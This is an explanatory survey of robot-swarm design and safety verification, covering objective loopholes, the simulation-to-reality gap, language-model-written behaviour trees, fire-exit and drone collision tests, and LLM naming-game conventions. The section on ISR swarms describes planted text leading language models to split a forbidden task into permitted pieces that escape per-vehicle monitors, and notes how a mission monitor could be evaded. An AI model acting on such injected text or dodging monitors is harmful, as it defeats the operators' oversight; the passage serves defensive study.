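The guarantee depends on conditions that the operators would have to maintain. The team's drone must start within reach of the base and must not travel further than a set distance in each cycle. The robots must all act in step, their radio range must never fall below the assumed value, and none may break down. There must also be enough relays in reserve to extend the chain. A rescue coordinator could track the reserve and ask the team to stop before the last relay launches. A loss of radio range behind a hill would be harder to notice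 in time, unless the robots reported their link strength.

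## Swarm controllers designed by optimisation and by language models

In the cases so far, people worked out each local rule by hand. In automatic design, a person defines how to score the whole swarm's performance, and a program searches for a local rule that scores well. In some newer systems, the user describes the task in a plain sentence and a language model writes the rule. With either method, the user doesn't have to work out what each robot should do, but someone still has to specify exactly what the swarm is for and check the result.

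### Turning a task into a score

Engineers call the score an objective function. Suppose 20 robots have 120 seconds to gather on a marked circle. The simplest objective is the number of robots on the circle when time runs out:

$$F_{\text{end}}=N(T)$$

Here $N(t)$ is the number of robots on the circle at time $t$, and $T$ is the end of the run. Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2015), in *AutoMoDe-Chocolate*, used a running total for a task like this. A camera system located the robots ten times a second, and the objective added up all 1,200 counts:

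$$F_{\text{sum}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}N(t)$$

The two objectives reward different behaviour, as a few invented runs show.

| What the robots do | End count | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 wander and reach the circle one second before the end | 20 | 200 |
| All 20 arrive at 70 seconds and stay | 20 | 10,000 |
| Ten arrive at 10 seconds and stay, and the other ten never come | 10 | 11,000 |
| All 20 arrive at 10 seconds and leave one second before the end | 0 | 21,800 |

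The end count gives full marks to a swarm that wanders for 119 seconds, provided all its robots are in the circle at the end, even if they push each other aside on the way or leave a moment later. The running total rewards early arrival, but it ranks half the swarm arriving early above the whole swarm arriving late, and the swarm with the highest running total in the table leaves the circle empty by the end. The right choice depends on what the circle is for. Robots sheltering from a hazard should be there throughout, while robots waiting for collection only need to be there at the end.

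One of the tasks in the 2015 study has a similar loophole. The robots had to spread out over an arena while avoiding three black circles, called "forbidden areas". The objective was the average distance, at the end of the run, from a point in the arena to the nearest robot outside the circles. A robot could therefore cross a forbidden area earlier in the run without penalty. If a robot finished in one, the swarm would lose only the coverage that robot could have provided elsewhere. This hardly matters in a laboratory, but it would matter if the circles represented people.

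A designer could subtract a penalty from the final count of robots on the circle, such as 0.01 points for every tenth of a second that a robot spends in a forbidden area. Ten seconds there would cancel the point earned by getting one more robot onto the circle. But a controller whose robots spent only five seconds there to gain that point would still score half a point higher. To rule out trespassing, the designer would have to reject every controller whose robots enter the area in any simulated run, and the ban would be only as reliable as the simulation.

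### Fifty numbers or twelve modules

Automatic design needs a set of possible controllers to search, as well as an objective and a simulator. Francesca's team, based mainly at the Université libre de Bruxelles, compared two approaches on the e-puck, a small two-wheeled robot. It can sense obstacles, light, the colour of the floor, and neighbours up to 70 centimetres away.

EvoStick, the team's standard example of an evolutionary method, searches for a neural network that turns 24 sensor values into two wheel speeds. Fifty adjustable numbers determine how the network does this. The program works as follows:

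1. Generate 100 networks at random.
2. Score each network in ten simulated runs.
3. Keep the best 20 unchanged.
4. Make 80 new networks by adding random amounts to the numbers in the best 20.
5. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out, then test the final group again and choose the network with the highest average score.

A budget of 200,000 simulated runs allows about 200 rounds.

AutoMoDe assembles controllers from a fixed set of 12 hand-written modules. Six are behaviours: explore, stop, approach the light, avoid the light, approach neighbours and avoid neighbours. The other six are conditions for switching between behaviours, such as a black floor, a certain number of neighbours or chance. A controller can have up to four behaviours, with up to four transitions out of each.

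In one example from the 2015 study, a robot approaches its neighbours until it reaches a black floor, then stops. Ten times a second, it has a 25% chance of starting to move again, so it stands still for 0.4 seconds on average. If the floor is still black after one step, it stops again. A person can work out from these rules that the robot will creep towards its neighbours across the black area, which would be hard to work out from EvoStick's 50 numbers.

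The first version of AutoMoDe, called Vanilla, samples many of these controllers at random. It tests them on one simulated case after another and drops any that do significantly worse than the others. A later version, Chocolate, repeats the process several times, each time sampling new controllers close to the survivors.

### Five tasks for twenty robots

*An Experiment in Automatic Design of Robot Swarms* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2014) compared EvoStick and Vanilla with human designers. Five researchers, all doctoral students with about two years' experience, each invented one task without knowing which modules Vanilla used. Each then wrote a controller for a second task in any way they liked and built one for a third from Vanilla's modules. They had four hours per task. The automatic methods took two hours and 20 minutes per task, on 400 processor cores.

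Everyone had to design in simulation and could not change the software after seeing it run on real robots. Each controller then ran ten times on 20 e-pucks.

| Task | Result on the real robots |
|---|---|
| Gather in a shelter with one open side | Vanilla and the students with modules did best, and EvoStick fell far short of its simulated score |
| Form a connected network over the largest possible area | EvoStick and the students with modules did best |
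| Spread out, avoiding the forbidden areas | All four methods were within a few centimetres of each other |
| Cover a white square and the edge of a black circle | EvoStick did significantly worse than the rest, and four runs left the square or the circle's edge without a single robot |
| Gather on a black circle | Vanilla did slightly better than the students and significantly better than EvoStick |

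Over all five tasks, the students with modules did best, followed by Vanilla. EvoStick and the students who programmed freely did significantly worse than both. When the team tested Chocolate on the same tasks in 2015, it did significantly better overall than Vanilla and the students with modules.

Vanilla's advantage over EvoStick seems to come from its modules, not from a better search method. In *AutoMoDe*, Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2012) had already tried EvoStick's type of network with Vanilla's search method, and the combination never did better than EvoStick.

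The students were surprised that they did better with 12 modules than when they programmed freely. The team suggests that a smaller choice of controllers leaves less room to fit the quirks of the simulator. That is plausible, but practice may have helped too, because every student programmed freely on the first day and used the modules on the second. Only one student tackled each task in each way, and all five came from the same laboratory. Francesca and colleagues accept that the group was too small to represent swarm engineers in general. Engineers would also normally rely on tests with real robots, which the students were not allowed to run.

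Even results on real robots can change from one occasion to the next. In the first round of the shelter task, Vanilla's controller did about as well on the robots as in simulation. In the second round, the same software performed significantly differently on the robots. By then the batteries and lamps had aged, the robots had new firmware, and the team had rebuilt the arena elsewhere.

### Why the better controller can lose

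The reality gap is the difference between how a swarm behaves in simulation and on real hardware. It can lower some controllers' scores more than others, so the best controller in simulation may not be the best on real robots. Suppose controller A gets 18 robots onto the circle in simulation by letting them slide along the wall, while controller B gets 14 there by a slower route through the middle. On a real floor, A's robots get stuck against the wall and only five arrive, while B still gets 12 there. Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, call this reversal a rank inversion.

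Friction of this kind probably caused trouble in a later experiment by Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*. They tested EvoStick and several more advanced ways of evolving networks on five tasks. In simulation, the networks did about as well as Chocolate's controllers, and sometimes better. On 20 real e-pucks, the networks did at best slightly better than robots moving at random, and the differences between the evolutionary methods disappeared. Chocolate's scores also fell, but by less. The real robots tended to get stuck in clusters, whereas the simulated ones slipped past each other and along the walls.

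A poor simulator can't be the whole explanation, because robots moving at random scored about the same in simulation and in reality. The team had also taken the usual precautions of adding noise to the simulation and varying the starting positions. They think the search had overfitted, producing networks that depended on details of the simulator. Ligot and Birattari support this by showing that scores can drop in much the same way when controllers are moved from the simulator used to design them to a different one.

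Ligot and Birattari also collected results for 1,021 controllers that researchers had tested on e-pucks. For every pair from the same study, they checked whether the controller with the better simulated score also did better on the robots. It did in only 47% of pairs, slightly less than the 50% expected by chance. Scores from a second simulator, not used in the design, correctly predicted the better controller in 54% of pairs.

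Simulated scores were particularly misleading for evolved networks. Ligot and Birattari measured the error as

$$\left(\frac{\text{predicted score}-\text{real score}}{\text{real score}}\right)^2$$

The median error for the networks was almost 26. Its square root is about 5.1, so a typical simulated score was about six times the real one. For controllers built from modules, the median was 0.1, so a typical prediction was off by about a third.

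These figures all come from e-pucks and one simulator, and the gap varies between settings. *Automatic off-line design of robot swarms* (2023) reports that EvoStick performed better than expected on a different robot, the Mercator. *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (2015) used evolution to design controllers for robots on open water. *Automatic Design of Robot Swarms* (Francesca and Birattari, 2016) reports that these controllers transferred well from simulation to ten robots, which returned to base, dispersed, clustered and monitored an area on a 330 by 190 metre stretch of water in Lisbon. The open water may have helped, since robots with more room are less likely to get stuck against walls or each other.

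### High scores without the intended result

The networks that failed on e-pucks scored well in simulation partly because of how the simulated robots moved, but they couldn't do the real task. A loophole in the objective is a different problem, because even real robots could earn a high score for unwanted behaviour. Francesca and colleagues don't report any examples of this from their five tasks. Someone who looked only at the scores would probably miss such behaviour. An automatic method keeps only the score from each simulated run, while the human designers could also watch the robots move.

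An objective can also lead the search to a dead end, because an early step towards a good solution may score lower than a useless behaviour and be dropped. In *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, Gomes, Urbano and Christensen instead rewarded controllers for behaving differently from earlier ones. This avoided dead ends in simulations of robots gathering together and sharing a charging station.

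*Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* describes semi-automatic design, in which a person inspects the result of a search, changes the settings and runs the search again. The person can notice a loophole between searches, but the quality of the result depends on their skill. In fully automatic design, people do not intervene after specifying the mission.

Some methods continue the search while the robots are working, so that the swarm can adapt to its surroundings. Francesca and Birattari point out that designers must then exclude dangerous controllers in advance, because the robots will try out candidates during the mission. The robots also have to judge each candidate by what they can measure locally, since there is no overhead camera to count how many robots are on the circle. Because the controller can change during the mission, an operator may become responsible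 for one that they did not approve at launch.

### From a sentence to a behaviour tree

Writing a good objective takes practice, so researchers have looked for easier ways to tell a swarm what to do. *Show me what you want* (2023) uses demonstrations, from which a technique called inverse reinforcement learning infers an objective. Majeed and Majid (2026), in *CommandSwarm*, let the user speak or type a command in one of several languages. Their system then does the following:

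1. Translate the command into English.
2. Run a safety filter, which rejects commands that it classifies as unsafe or outside the system's purpose.
3. Give the command to a language model, with a list of permitted actions and conditions.
4. Have the model write a behaviour tree.
5. Run a parser, a program that rejects the tree if it has the wrong format or contains anything that isn't on the list.
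6. Run an accepted tree in a simulator.

A behaviour tree arranges actions and conditions into branches. A "sequence" runs its parts in order and stops if one fails. A "fallback" tries its parts in order until one succeeds. In one of Majeed and Majid's test scenarios, the robots must wander until they detect a target, approach it and turn red to signal success. A suitable tree could look like this:

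- Fallback
  - Sequence: check for a target, approach it, turn red
  - Wander

If no target is in range, the check fails, so the whole sequence fails and the robot wanders. Once the robot detects a target, it approaches the target and then changes colour.

Majeed and Majid compared 11 fairly small language models and chose Falcon3-Instruct-10B for further training on 2,063 artificial pairs of commands and trees. They tested it on 50 other commands, with up to two worked examples in the prompt.

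| Worked examples in the prompt | Trees accepted before training | Trees accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 50 | 36 of 50 |
| One | 43 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Two | 47 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

The training improved the results a lot when the prompt had no examples, which is how an ordinary user would probably want to use the system. With two examples in the prompt, the gain was only two trees, too few to mean much on a test of this size.

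### Accepted trees that are wrong

The parser checks a tree's form and vocabulary, but Majeed and Majid warn that a tree it accepts can still be wrong. A few variations on the tree above show how.

| Change to the tree | Parser's decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Turn green instead of red | Accept | The robot gives the wrong signal |
| Turn red before approaching | Accept | The robot signals success too early |
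| Swap the two branches of the fallback | Accept | The robot may wander forever and ignore the target |
| Add an action that isn't on the list | Reject | Nothing runs |

The other two measures don't solve this problem. BLEU counts short runs of words that the generated tree shares with a reference tree, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order. A tree with "green" in place of "red" would score well on both, and a correct tree with a different structure could score badly. Training raised the BLEU score from 0.267 to 0.663 when the prompt contained no examples, so the trees became more like the reference trees. Majeed and Majid leave it to future work to score trees by whether the swarm completes its task, so their results don't show how many of the 36 accepted trees were right.

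A correct tree may still produce a bad result for the group. If all 20 robots detect the same target, they may crowd around it and leave the rest of the area unsearched, even though every robot would have done what the user asked. Neither the filter nor the parser predicts how the robots will affect each other.

The safety filter is similarly limited because it classifies the sentence before there is a tree to examine. "Form a line at the centre" would probably pass even if the line blocked a fire exit. Majeed and Majid did not test the filter separately on unsafe commands. They mention RoboGuard, a 2025 system whose designers argue that safety rules should take the robot's surroundings into account. Such rules would help with the fire exit if the system knew where it was.

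CommandSwarm gives people more to inspect than an evolved network does. Majeed and Majid suggest logging each accepted command with its translation, the behaviour tree, the parser's result and what happened when the tree ran. An investigator could then tell whether a mistake began in the translation or in the tree. They also recommend requiring an operator's approval for sensitive tasks. But the system is meant for people who can't program a swarm, and many of them may not be able to check a behaviour tree. A plain-language summary of the tree would help, as long as it came from a fixed program and not from the model, which may have got the command wrong.

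Real deployment would also need an emergency stop, as Majeed and Majid recommend. It should bypass the language model, because translation alone takes about 4 seconds for a spoken command and 5.5 seconds for a typed one. At the e-puck's top speed of 16 centimetres per second, a robot would travel about 64 centimetres before the system had translated a spoken "stop".

### Robots with different temperaments

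Most research on automatic design has used identical robots in surroundings that don't change. *Automatically designing robot swarms in environments populated by other robots* (2024) applies automatic design to shepherding, in which some robots herd others. *Automatic design of stigmergy-based behaviours for robot swarms* deals with robots that coordinate through marks they leave in their surroundings. Its researchers adapted EvoStick for comparison. The resulting network has 427 adjustable numbers instead of 50, so it is even harder for a person to interpret.

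Hunt (2026), in *Temperament Engineering*, proposes giving robots a few settings that people can understand. Each setting runs from 0 to 1 and describes a trait such as boldness, activity or sociability. The designer chooses how to spread the values across the swarm. For example, most robots might patrol steadily while a few stay ready for short bursts of activity. A setting can also change with the robot's circumstances:

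$$\tau(c)=\tau_0+\beta(c-\bar c)$$

Here $\tau_0$ is the robot's usual setting, $c$ is a measurement such as battery charge, $\bar c$ is its expected value, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the robot responds. Suppose a robot's usual activity is 0.5, its expected charge is 60% and $\beta$ is 0.5. When the charge falls to 20%, its activity drops to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.6) = 0.3.

Hunt argues that an operator who can't follow how a neural network works can still understand a setting like "boldness = 0.2", adjust it and predict roughly how the robot will behave. That seems reasonable for one robot, but the effect on a group needs separate testing. The alignment weight in the flocking model was just as easy to understand, yet the flock broke up at a value between two that worked.

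## Safety tests of a robot cloakroom and of drones in flight

Researchers in Bristol tested five cloakroom robots before any deployment and found that they would block the fire exit. A team in the United States gave eight drones a program that checks for collisions during flight, and it caught every collision the team tried to cause. The drones' requirement was easier to check, because two drones can work out between them whether they are about to collide, while two robots can't tell whether a whole cloakroom is running properly.

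### Requirements for a whole cloakroom

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, describe a swarm that would store and return coats at events with 50 to 10,000 guests. Their test used only five robots, each 25 centimetres wide, which had to find three carriers (small platforms for holding items) in an arena 3.7 metres square and take them to a strip along one wall. Each robot wandered at random until it found a carrier, then drove underneath, lifted it and kept wandering until it reached the strip.

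The swarm had to obey these rules:

- No robot may ever enter the red zone, an area of 85 by 185 centimetres in front of the fire exit.
- No more than one robot at a time may be in the amber zone, a 50-centimetre buffer around the red one.
- Fewer than 10% of the robots may be stationary outside the delivery site at any time. A robot counts as stationary if it hasn't moved for more than ten seconds.

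The meaning of a group requirement can depend on the size of the group. Under the 10% rule, nine robots in a swarm of 100 may stand still, but none may in a swarm of five, because one robot is already 20% of the swarm.

The rules come from an earlier paper by many of the same researchers. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, point out that existing safety standards for robots cover individual machines and not what a group of them might do. They adapted guidance for machine learning into a process with six stages:

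1. Scope. Identify the hazards that the whole swarm could cause, such as a blocked escape route, and describe the robots and their surroundings.
2. Requirements. Turn the hazards into measurable limits for normal operation, for partial failures and for the worst case.
3. Data. Decide which tests, surroundings and measurements will count as evidence.
4. Design. Write or evolve a local rule and test how well the group performs.
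5. Verification. Check each requirement with a method that suits it.
6. Deployment. Put the rule on the real robots, log the expected differences from the tests, and test again with a way to shut down the whole swarm in an emergency.

At each stage, the developers write an argument that links their evidence to a safety claim. Together, these arguments form a safety case that an outsider can examine. The developers can return to an earlier stage when they find a problem.

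AERoS requires a lot of foresight. In the cloakroom example, robots must stay below 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of a guest. If half the robots have motor faults, hard collisions must rise by less than 0.1%. A safety engineer reviewed the requirements, and the researchers tried out all of them in simulation except a rule that people must carry devices that let the robots locate them. The researchers had not yet worked through an example of the whole process, so AERoS is better seen as a checklist than as a method with a record of preventing accidents.

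### A model built from simulated runs

For the cloakroom study, the Bristol team described the swarm with a state machine. A robot is always searching, picking up a carrier, dropping one off, or avoiding an obstacle during one of those three activities, which makes six states. At each time step, a searching robot has a probability $P_a$ of having to avoid something. If it doesn't, it has a probability $P_s$ of finding a carrier, so its chance of starting a pickup is

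$$(1-P_a)\,P_s$$

If $P_a$ is 20% and $P_s$ is 10%, then in the next step the robot has a 20% chance of avoiding an obstacle, an 8% chance of starting a pickup and a 72% chance of continuing to search. The model uses counting abstraction, so it doesn't track individual robots.

The probabilities came from two simulators. The team ran a simple one 1,000 times, for 200 simulated seconds each. In it, robots recognise every object correctly, and carriers disappear once delivered. The team also ran a more detailed simulator ten times, which includes friction, gravity and realistic noise. In that one, delivered carriers stay on the floor, and the robots run the same code as the physical ones. The team averaged the runs from each simulator, sorted the probabilities into five levels to keep the models small, and checked about 55 properties with the probabilistic model checker PRISM.

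The model used to check the alpha algorithm came from the robots' rule, but the Bristol models contain only an averaged version of what happened in the simulations. Even if a requirement had passed, a rare violation could have been missing from the runs or lost in the averaging.

Building the models also revealed other problems. The simple simulator originally had no separate state for dropping off a carrier, and the designers added one after the verification engineers commented on it. In the simple simulations, the robots spent more time avoiding obstacles than working. This could lead to livelock, in which robots keep getting out of each other's way and never finish anything. The team plans to put random time limits on avoidance.

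### Robots in front of the fire exit

PRISM found a violation of the fire-exit rule at timestep 11. Each step stands for one second, so a robot had entered the red zone about 11 seconds into the run. The red zone was occupied in 14 of 200 steps in the model built from the simple simulations, compared with 46 in the model built from the detailed ones.

The team then ran five trials with physical robots, tracked by cameras around the arena. These robots broke the rule for even longer.

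| Average time in a 200-second run | Detailed simulation | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 seconds | 73 seconds |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 seconds | 44 seconds |
| One robot in the amber zone | 31 seconds | 80 seconds |

The simulations and the trials show that this design breaks the fire-exit rule. The rule is that no robot may ever enter, so one clear case is enough to show a violation, and two simulators and a set of physical robots are very unlikely to have all produced the same false result. Their agreement also gives the developers a good reason to pay for a redesign.

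The team could have predicted the violation with a simple hand calculation, though. The robots apparently could not recognise the fire exit, since the coloured tape on the floor was only for human observers. The red zone covers about 11% of the arena, so if five robots were scattered at random, at least one would be in the zone about 46% of the time, or 91 seconds out of 200. The real robots start on the other side of the arena, so the figure should be somewhat lower. The team's methods should be more useful for checking the next design, in which a Bluetooth beacon could mark the exit and the robots would avoid it.

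Five trials are too few to measure the difference between simulation and reality. Abeywickrama and colleagues expect individual runs to vary because the robots move at random, and say that enough physical trials to average out the variation would cost too much. The cameras could also lose track of a robot when it was under a carrier, and one robot's position was missing for 22.8 seconds. The 73-second average could therefore be too high or too low.

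Five trials would be even less use for showing that a new design is safe. Suppose the redesigned robots still entered the red zone in a proportion $p$ of runs. The chance of seeing no violation in $n$ independent runs is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If the failure rate $p$ were 45%, five clean runs in a row would still happen about 5% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 clean runs. Even a 1% failure rate would be a problem, because the chance of at least one violation during four hours at a cloakroom, or 72 periods of 200 seconds, would be about 52%.

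Some of the AERoS requirements need even more testing. One allows less than one hard collision in a day of faultless operation. The five physical trials total 17 minutes and the ten detailed simulations 33 minutes. Only the simple simulations cover more than a day, and their robots recognise every object perfectly. The physical trials also had no guests in the arena and didn't test the rule about stationary robots.

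*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report from a workshop of specialists in verification and robotics, leaves open how to combine such different kinds of evidence, including whether results from different methods deserve different levels of confidence and whether they can be combined into a single figure. The report also describes tests of a robot arm for removing space debris. The arm's requirements seemed satisfactory in simulation, but tests on a physical arm revealed the limits of the hardware.

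### A box around every drone

Runtime verification checks a requirement while the system operates, so that the system or its operator can react before a violation. The check has to produce an answer quickly from whatever information is available, but it doesn't need to predict every situation.

Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) tested such a check outdoors in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*. Outdoor tests are rare. Of the 330 recent conference papers they surveyed on controlling, verifying or managing swarms, only 8% included any outdoor experiment, and only about three (1%) used more than three aircraft.

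Their eight drones each carry a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. Every half-second, each drone does the following:

1. Estimate its own position and velocity, with a margin for GPS error.
2. Calculate a box that contains everywhere it could be during the next four seconds.
3. Broadcast the box to the other drones.
4. Compare its own box with each one that arrives. If two boxes overlap, brake and hover until the ground station sends an all-clear.

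A drone calculates only its own box and relies on its neighbours to send theirs. Suppose drones A and B are 60 metres apart and flying straight at each other, each at 10 metres per second, so they would collide after three seconds if neither braked. Ignoring the margins, A's box runs from 0 to 40 metres along the line between them and B's from 20 to 60. The boxes overlap, so both drones brake.

The boxes are deliberately too large, which can cause false alarms. For example, A might fly east towards a point 35 metres away while B starts from that point and flies north. By the time A gets there, B is 35 metres further north. But each box covers the whole four seconds, so the two boxes overlap and the drones stop unnecessarily.

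The check can also miss a collision if a drone leaves its box. The calculation uses a simple model in which a drone keeps roughly its current velocity. A drone that swerves may leave the box its neighbours have received, and they won't detect this until a new box arrives.

### Computing time and lost messages

A drone can make its box tighter by dividing the four seconds into shorter steps and repeating the calculation. The team allowed 5 milliseconds for this. In the first flights it took up to 16, because the program began another round whenever any time was left, even if it couldn't finish. The team measured how long the rounds took and fitted a curve to the total time, in microseconds, for $n$ rounds:

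$$t = 416.8\,e^{0.6537n}$$

Three rounds take about 3 milliseconds and four take about 5.7, so a drone with a 5-millisecond limit should stop after three. With this prediction built in, the longest calculation in the second set of flights took 5.3 milliseconds.

Radio delay was a much bigger problem. A message typically took between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds to arrive, roughly a hundred times as long as calculating the box. The slowest message in the second set of flights took almost 2.8 seconds. A drone at top speed travels 28 metres in that time, and only 1.2 seconds of the four-second forecast are left when the message arrives.

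About 40% of the messages never arrived. If losses are independent, the chance of losing five in a row is $0.4^5$, or about 1%, so Phillips and colleagues wanted five attempts before any collision. The fifth message leaves four intervals after the first and then takes time to arrive. If $T$ is the length of the forecast and $\tau_b$ is the delay, the interval between messages can therefore be at most

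$$\frac{T-\tau_b}{4}$$

The paper's formula adds the delay instead of subtracting it, which seems to be an error. With a four-second forecast and a half-second delay, the corrected limit on the interval between messages is 0.875 seconds, so the team's half-second interval is short enough. With the longest delay, the limit drops to 0.3 seconds, so the half-second interval is too long. Only three messages could arrive in time, and the chance of receiving at least one would be about 94%.

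Even the 99% figure is optimistic, because the formula allows no time for braking and message losses are often not independent. If a hill or a jammer blocks a radio link, all five messages may fail together.

Phillips and colleagues calculate that the onboard computer could handle 3,968 drones. With the slower overlap checks from the second set of flights, the same calculation gives only about 630. They expect the radio network to fail long before either limit. This problem did not show up in their simulator, where messages arrived without losses or realistic delays.

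### Collisions on command

The team made 140 individual drone flights in six swarm deployments. To put the drones on a collision course, the ground station ordered them all to fly to the same point at the same height. The drones detected the danger every time, on average 3.2 seconds before they would have collided. This roughly matches the four-second forecast minus a typical radio delay and part of the half-second wait between checks.

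This is good evidence that the method works on cheap hardware in wind and with poor radio contact. The number of independent tests is less clear, because the paper gives 140 as both the number of flights and the number of forced collisions. If there were 140 independent tests, the results would make a failure rate above about 2% unlikely. But eight drones that brake after the same command share weather, software and a radio network, so counting each drone as a separate test overstates the evidence.

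The flights are also a poor guide to the number of false alarms, because the planned mission had no manoeuvres that should have triggered an alarm. The check would have much more to react to in a swarm flying in tight formation.

### Why mission success is harder to check

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* uses the standard distinction between safety (something bad never happens) and liveness (something good eventually happens). For a swarm searching for people, avoiding collisions is a safety requirement and finishing the search is a liveness requirement. A swarm can meet the first without meeting the second, for example by hovering in place forever.

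A monitor can prove that a safety requirement has failed by identifying the moment it was violated. It can't do this for "the robots will eventually return every coat", because the robots could always return a missing coat later. With a deadline, such as "every coat is back by midnight", the monitor can detect a failure, but only when it is too late to prevent it. An earlier warning would require forecasting the whole swarm's work, which is much harder than forecasting one drone's flight over four seconds.

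The amount of information matters too. The following comparison applies runtime checking to requirements from both studies, with the coat deadline added.

| Requirement | Information a monitor needs | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Two drones don't collide | Two boxes | Both drones brake |
| No robot enters the red zone | One robot's position and the zone's location | That robot turns back |
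| No more than one robot is in the amber zone | The positions of all robots near it | One robot leaves, once they have settled which |
| Fewer than 10% of robots are stationary | Every robot's state and the size of the swarm | Depends on why they stopped |
| Every coat is back by midnight | The location of every coat and the swarm's rate of progress | Add robots, change the plan or call for staff |

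A quadcopter also has a simple response that is usually safe, which is to stop in mid-air, but the cloakroom robots have no equivalent. A robot that stopped as soon as it detected that it was in the red zone would block the fire exit. Several robots that stopped in the middle of the room to avoid each other would break the rule about stationary robots. Designers therefore need to test the emergency response against all the requirements, not only the one that triggers it.

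### When every robot obeys and the swarm doesn't

A swarm can break a rule even when every robot stays within its own limits. Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues built a monitor for such cases, described in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026). ISR stands for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. In their simulated mission, three drones and a ground vehicle use language models to interpret orders and plan tasks, while conventional software controls their movement.

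The mission limits radio traffic to make the swarm harder to detect. Suppose each vehicle may send up to 500 bytes within a set period, and the whole swarm up to 900. If all four vehicles send 300 bytes, each is well below its own limit, but the total of 1,200 exceeds the swarm's limit. A monitor on any one vehicle would not detect this violation.

The same problem arises with tasks. The swarm's orders forbid it to compile a full profile of a protected site without permission. In the test, an attacker planted text in the mission data that led the language models to split this job into parts, each of which a single vehicle was allowed to do. The monitors on the individual vehicles missed all three of the mission's violations: the forbidden profile, the excess radio traffic and an unauthorised entry into a restricted zone.

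Kekatos and colleagues' system has three levels. A monitor on each vehicle checks that vehicle's local limits, a squad coordinator combines reports from vehicles near each other, and a mission monitor checks the rules for the whole swarm. When it had reports from all four vehicles, the mission monitor detected all three violations.

The system also detects missing reports. Suppose one vehicle's reports are lost in the radio example. The other three add up to exactly 900 bytes, so an ordinary monitor would report that the swarm is within its limit. Kekatos and colleagues number every report, so a gap in the numbers shows that one is missing. A central clock also shows when a vehicle has stopped reporting. In either case, the monitor changes its verdict from "no violation" to "unknown".

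They compared the two kinds of monitor in a run without faults, a run with a lost report and a run with a jammed vehicle. Each run had three violations, making nine in total. Both monitors found the same six. For the other three, the ordinary monitor gave a false all-clear, while the new one reported "unknown", so a commander would have known that it might have missed some violations.

The system needs a time limit after which a vehicle's silence counts as missing evidence. With a two-second limit, the monitor wrongly flagged a silence about three times per mission. With a ten-second limit, it made no such mistakes but took about nine seconds to detect jamming. Five seconds was a reasonable compromise, with one false alarm every two missions.

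### What the mission monitor leaves unproved

All of these results come from simulation, although some runs used real messaging software and a realistic flight simulator. Kekatos and colleagues warn that their perfect scores come from controlled experiments and don't measure accuracy in the field. Their messaging software resends lost reports, and in one test it delivered all 1,000 despite a 10% loss rate. Phillips and colleagues' radios had a loss rate of about 40%. At that rate, resending would take longer, and a monitor would often have to return "unknown" while it waited for evidence.

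There is also no complete proof that the monitor's answers are right. Kekatos and colleagues outline an argument that covers violations that a set of recorded events can establish and no further event can undo. Too much radio traffic is such a violation, since another report can only increase the total. Entering a restricted zone doesn't seem to be one, because the commander's permission makes an entry legitimate. If the record of that permission were lost, the monitor could report a violation that never happened.

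The monitor also relies on accurate reports from the vehicles. The main design assumes that an attacker can mislead a vehicle's language model or jam its radio but can't make it send false reports. In an extra test, the vehicles under-reported their radio traffic, and the monitor caught this only because an independent receiver was measuring the traffic. The monitor checks only written rules, and only within a chosen period, so an attacker could avoid detection by spreading a forbidden task over several missions.

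For each violation, the monitor lists the vehicles and events that contributed to it. In all six cases where the researchers knew which vehicles were involved, the list was correct. This improves on the potato network, whose operators had to reconstruct what happened from gaps in the data.

But a list of vehicles doesn't explain why they acted. For the attack, the list would contain four vehicles that had each carried out a permitted task, while the cause was text that their language models had processed. An investigator would also need a record of that text, the tasks that the models assigned because of it, and any warning that reached the commander. If the monitor had returned "unknown", the record should include what the commander did next, because continuing the mission would then have been a human decision.

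## Group conventions among language-model agents

Groups of language models can form shared conventions even when nobody has given the group a goal. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) showed this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. Their software agents were copies of a language model, and each had to pick the same name as its partner. Groups of 24 agreed on one name without a leader. The groups often favoured a particular name, even when an agent tested alone had no preference.

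### The naming game

The naming game is a standard model of how people come to share a word that nobody imposed. In this version, the agents do the following:

1. A program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses a name from a list, without seeing the other's choice. The list is in a new random order each time.
3. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent remembers its last five meetings, including both names and the points.

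The agents have no information that they belong to a group. Their prompt describes a game between two players, so a round with a new partner looks like another round with the same one. The prompt includes an instruction to maximise their own points, but no strategy for doing so.

Suppose four agents start with empty memories and can choose between the names Q and M.

| Meeting | Pair | Names chosen | Points for each |
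|---|---|---|---|
| First | A and B | Q and M | −50 |
| First | C and D | M and M | +100 |
| Second | A and C | M and M | +100 |
| Second | B and D | Q and M | −50 |
| Third | A and B | M and M | +100 |
| Third | C and D | M and Q | −50 |

The pairings and first choices are invented, but each later choice is the most likely one for an agent with that history, according to probabilities that Ashery and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1. B chooses M and fails to match, switches to its partner's name, fails again and goes back to M. By the third meeting, three of the four agents are choosing M. The team found that an agent that matched in its first meeting kept the name it had chosen 99.4% of the time, and one that failed switched 97.3% of the time.

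The team tested Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in groups of 24 agents of the same model, with ten names. All the models formed conventions, and all but Llama 2 did so within 15 rounds. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, defines a round as one meeting per member of the population. If the first study counted rounds the same way, 15 rounds would be 360 meetings, or 30 for each agent.

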